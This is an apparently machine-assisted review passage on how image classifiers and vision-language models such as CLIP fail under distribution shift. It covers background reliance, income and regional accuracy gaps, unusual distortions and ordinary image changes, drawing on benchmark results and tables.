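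The CounterAnimal project's website, titled *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, calls ImageNet models more robust than CLIP. That ranking depends on how the researchers divided the photographs into common and unusual backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) criticises the use of accuracy to divide them, because a model can fail on an unusual background for other reasons and can succeed on a common one by using the background. In one example, CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water. A test that selects images by one model's errors also tends to be hardest for similar models, as ImageNet-A is for ResNet-50. To the extent that CLIP's errors guided the division, CounterAnimal is better evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds than that ImageNet models are generally less prone to such errors.

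CLIP also relies on backgrounds in Waterbirds, a dataset that *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes as cut-out birds pasted onto land or water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of land birds on land but 90.5% on water. CLIPpy, a variant trained on 12 million image-text pairs instead of 400 million, was less sensitive to the background. Training on 400 million pairs therefore did not remove the problem, and more data is not the only way to reduce it.

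*From What to How* (2025) searched for internal features that make CLIP confident in a class more often than they should, and found over 220 failure cases. They included spurious visual features, ambiguous names such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and words written in the picture. CLIP resisted spurious features better than linear classifiers did, but handled ambiguous names and written words significantly worse. Larger CLIP models did better on the test of spurious features.

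CLIP's better results here do not necessarily contradict CounterAnimal. A model does worst on a test whose biases match those of its training data, and web images and ImageNet have different biases. Neither test alone is therefore a good basis for ranking the two kinds of model.

Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that CLIP's training objective cannot add robustness to these features. Xue and colleagues had earlier proved that it can, but only under certain conditions, such as when captions describe more than the class. Web captions often don't, so Xue and colleagues' result may rarely apply in practice.

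### Homes in different countries and at different incomes

Household objects look different in different homes. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of such objects, with each household's income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six recognition systems on it and found that accuracy rose with income. The pattern also held within the 2,221 photographs from India, so differences between countries can't be the whole explanation. One of Facebook's systems ranged from roughly 60% to 90% accuracy across countries.

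Better models have not closed the gap in accuracy between photographs from Europe and from Africa. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) found that, on Dollar Street, the gap was larger for models with better benchmark scores. On GeoDE, another set of everyday objects from different regions, the gap did not change significantly with benchmark scores.

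*STAMP* (2026) introduces a way to predict which models will do well under distribution shift without any data from the shifted distribution, and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street images from households with monthly incomes between \$210 and \$1,841. The models it ranked highest did better than lower-ranked models at every income level, but their advantage in percentage points was larger on images from richer homes.

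The gap can widen even when accuracy rises by the same proportion for every group. Suppose a better model raises accuracy by a third, from 60% to 80% in rich homes and from 45% to 60% in poor ones. The gap grows from 15 points to 20. Effective robustness would not necessarily reveal this problem, because ordinary models have the same gap.

Ordinary ImageNet accuracy also correlated strongly with accuracy on Dollar Street (rank correlation 0.902 across models), so general progress in recognition does carry over to these photographs, but unequally.

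One likely cause is the training data. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) reviews studies that point to the limited geographic range of the training images and examine the use of English as the base language for collecting them. A larger web crawl may not help much with either. Udandarao and colleagues found that the same concepts tend to be rare in every web dataset, and photographs of stoves or soap in poor households may be rare in all of them too. Collecting more photographs from those homes would address the shortage directly.

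### Distortions that the web does not contain

Li and colleagues built LAION-C from six distortions that are very unlikely to occur in web images, unlike blur and noise. They applied each at five strengths to ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad classes, such as boats, dogs and chairs.

To check that the distortions were new, they compared each test's images with LAION's using the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger when the features of two image sets differ more. LAION-C was clearly further from LAION, at about 70, than ImageNet-C, the older test with blur and noise, at about 40. Neither the distance nor the low scores prove that a distortion is absent from the web.

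Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 19 people in a laboratory. The people viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five distortion strengths. The best model varies by distortion.

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Best model (%) | Best person (%) | Average person (%) |
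|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as short vertical strokes | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitch | Shifts parts of it and its colour channels sideways | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
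| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other pictures | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | | 67.5 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

GPT-4o scored just 54.1% on the test, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet 19.9% (random guessing would score about 6%). Even so, the best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, and GPT-4o beat the average person. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their successors may well score higher. Unfamiliar distortions are therefore a weak example of something that people can do and pretrained models can't.

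Fine-tuning a large CLIP-based model on other photographs with the same distortions raised its accuracy on the vertical-lines distortion from 51.2% to 93.6%. The distorted images therefore held more usable information than the original model had extracted.

High scores on LAION-C also do not show that the models recognise objects as people do, because the models and the people made mistakes on different pictures. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models classify such pictures from what is left of the background. A model that identifies a boat by the water around it would do better on LAION-C but worse on a photograph of a boat in a car park. A model can therefore do well on LAION-C and still rely on backgrounds, which is the weakness that CounterAnimal exposes.

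### Ordinary image changes and vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models of this kind from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. The researchers altered the pictures in 49 ways, most at three strengths, for 133 settings in all. The questions came from MMBench, which mainly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which tests reasoning in academic subjects. The main results average over nine of the models.

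| Change to the picture | Loss of accuracy on MMBench (points) | Loss of accuracy on MMMU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Left-right flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Conversion to grey | 3.2 | 0.4 |

How bad an image looks to a person poorly predicts how much a model's score will drop. Mild glass blur, which slightly displaces nearby pixels, lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered them by 1.6. Strong upsampling, which resamples the image, and elastic warping caused the largest drops. Each model's largest drop on MMBench was between 26.3 and 33.9 points. Depending on the model, 64% to 91% of mild changes lowered scores by no more than one point.

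The smaller losses on MMMU-Pro don't mean that the models see better there. Saxena and colleagues measure how much a model relies on the picture by its visual gain,

$$VG=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{with picture}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{without picture}},$$

and divide each loss by this number. The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where models can answer many questions from the text alone. A loss of 6 points would be about 13% of the visual gain on MMBench but about half of it on MMMU-Pro. Strong upsampling removed 65.6% of the visual gain on MMBench and 72.9% on MMMU-Pro.

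Some of the losses may reflect changes in the correct answer rather than recognition errors, because the questions stayed the same when the images changed. Flipping an image left to right could reverse the answer to a question about which object is on the left, and inverting the colours could change the answer to a question about colour. This can't explain the effect of glass blur, which leaves the objects where they are. The samples were also modest, with 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, so losses of a point or two mean little.

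More parameters did not reliably help. On MMBench, the Qwen models with 4 and 30 billion parameters both lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8% of the settings. Saxena and colleagues suspect the network design is the cause. Vision transformers cut a picture into small patches, and warping or resampling changes what each patch contains, while darkening preserves the shapes in it. The researchers did not test this explanation or vary the pretraining data.

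Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining gives substantial effective robustness to upside-down images. The results for flipped images are consistent with this finding, because a pretrained model can lose less accuracy than one trained from scratch and still lose a lot.

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested how 22 models, including CLIP, robust CLIP and the newer image-text model SigLIP 2, handle changes in what a picture shows. For one test, they used a search algorithm to find descriptions of animals, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", whose generated pictures would fool a classifier. Over 84% of the pictures fooled the classifier the search targeted. CLIP classified 38.25% of the final set correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten animals.

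Robust CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned with adversarial training, did worse than standard CLIP on most of these tests. It scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading text attached. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding that robustness to adversarial attacks does not predict robustness to natural shifts. SigLIP 2 did best overall. Jia and colleagues suggest that its training data may be more varied or better targeted, but they did not test this by varying the data.

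CLIP's attention also moved from the object to any text in the picture, which fits the weakness with written words reported in *From What to How*. Web captions often repeat words visible in the image, so reading the text is a useful shortcut during pretraining, but it becomes a weakness when an apple has a sticker with the name of something else.

### What the remaining failures have in common

Novelty alone does not explain these failures. The best models did better than people on LAION-C, whose distortions were about as strange as its designers could make them, but CLIP models struggled with the ordinary photographs in CounterAnimal. In CounterAnimal, CelebA and the tests with misleading text, the training data contain a pattern that is usually right, and the test contains cases where it is wrong. Minimizing average error rewards a model for using that pattern. Recognizing objects in poor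 homes is a related problem, because the training data show some versions of an object much more often than others.

This explains why more data from the same source may not help much. A larger sample has more polar bears on grass but also more on snow, in about the same proportion. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that more images from the same source leave effective robustness unchanged. The large remaining errors on TerraIncognita's wildlife cameras and the hospital signals in pathology models probably have a similar cause, since in both cases the place where an image was taken can help predict its label.

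The explanation has limits. Scale did reduce the problem on CounterAnimal, perhaps because a larger network can learn both the animal's features and the background's, or because it learns more from rare counterexamples. Sensitivity to warping and resampling may have a different cause, such as the way networks divide images into patches. And Cohen-Wang and colleagues corrected a bias with 64 images, so a failure that persists after more pretraining can take little data to fix once someone has identified it.

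It is also hard to judge from the tests how much of the problem remains. Tests built from images that fooled some model, such as the generated animal pictures, exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use. Scores from 2023 and 2024 can be out of date. The VLM-RobustBench results are recent, but they cover only open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, and the largest proprietary models may behave differently.
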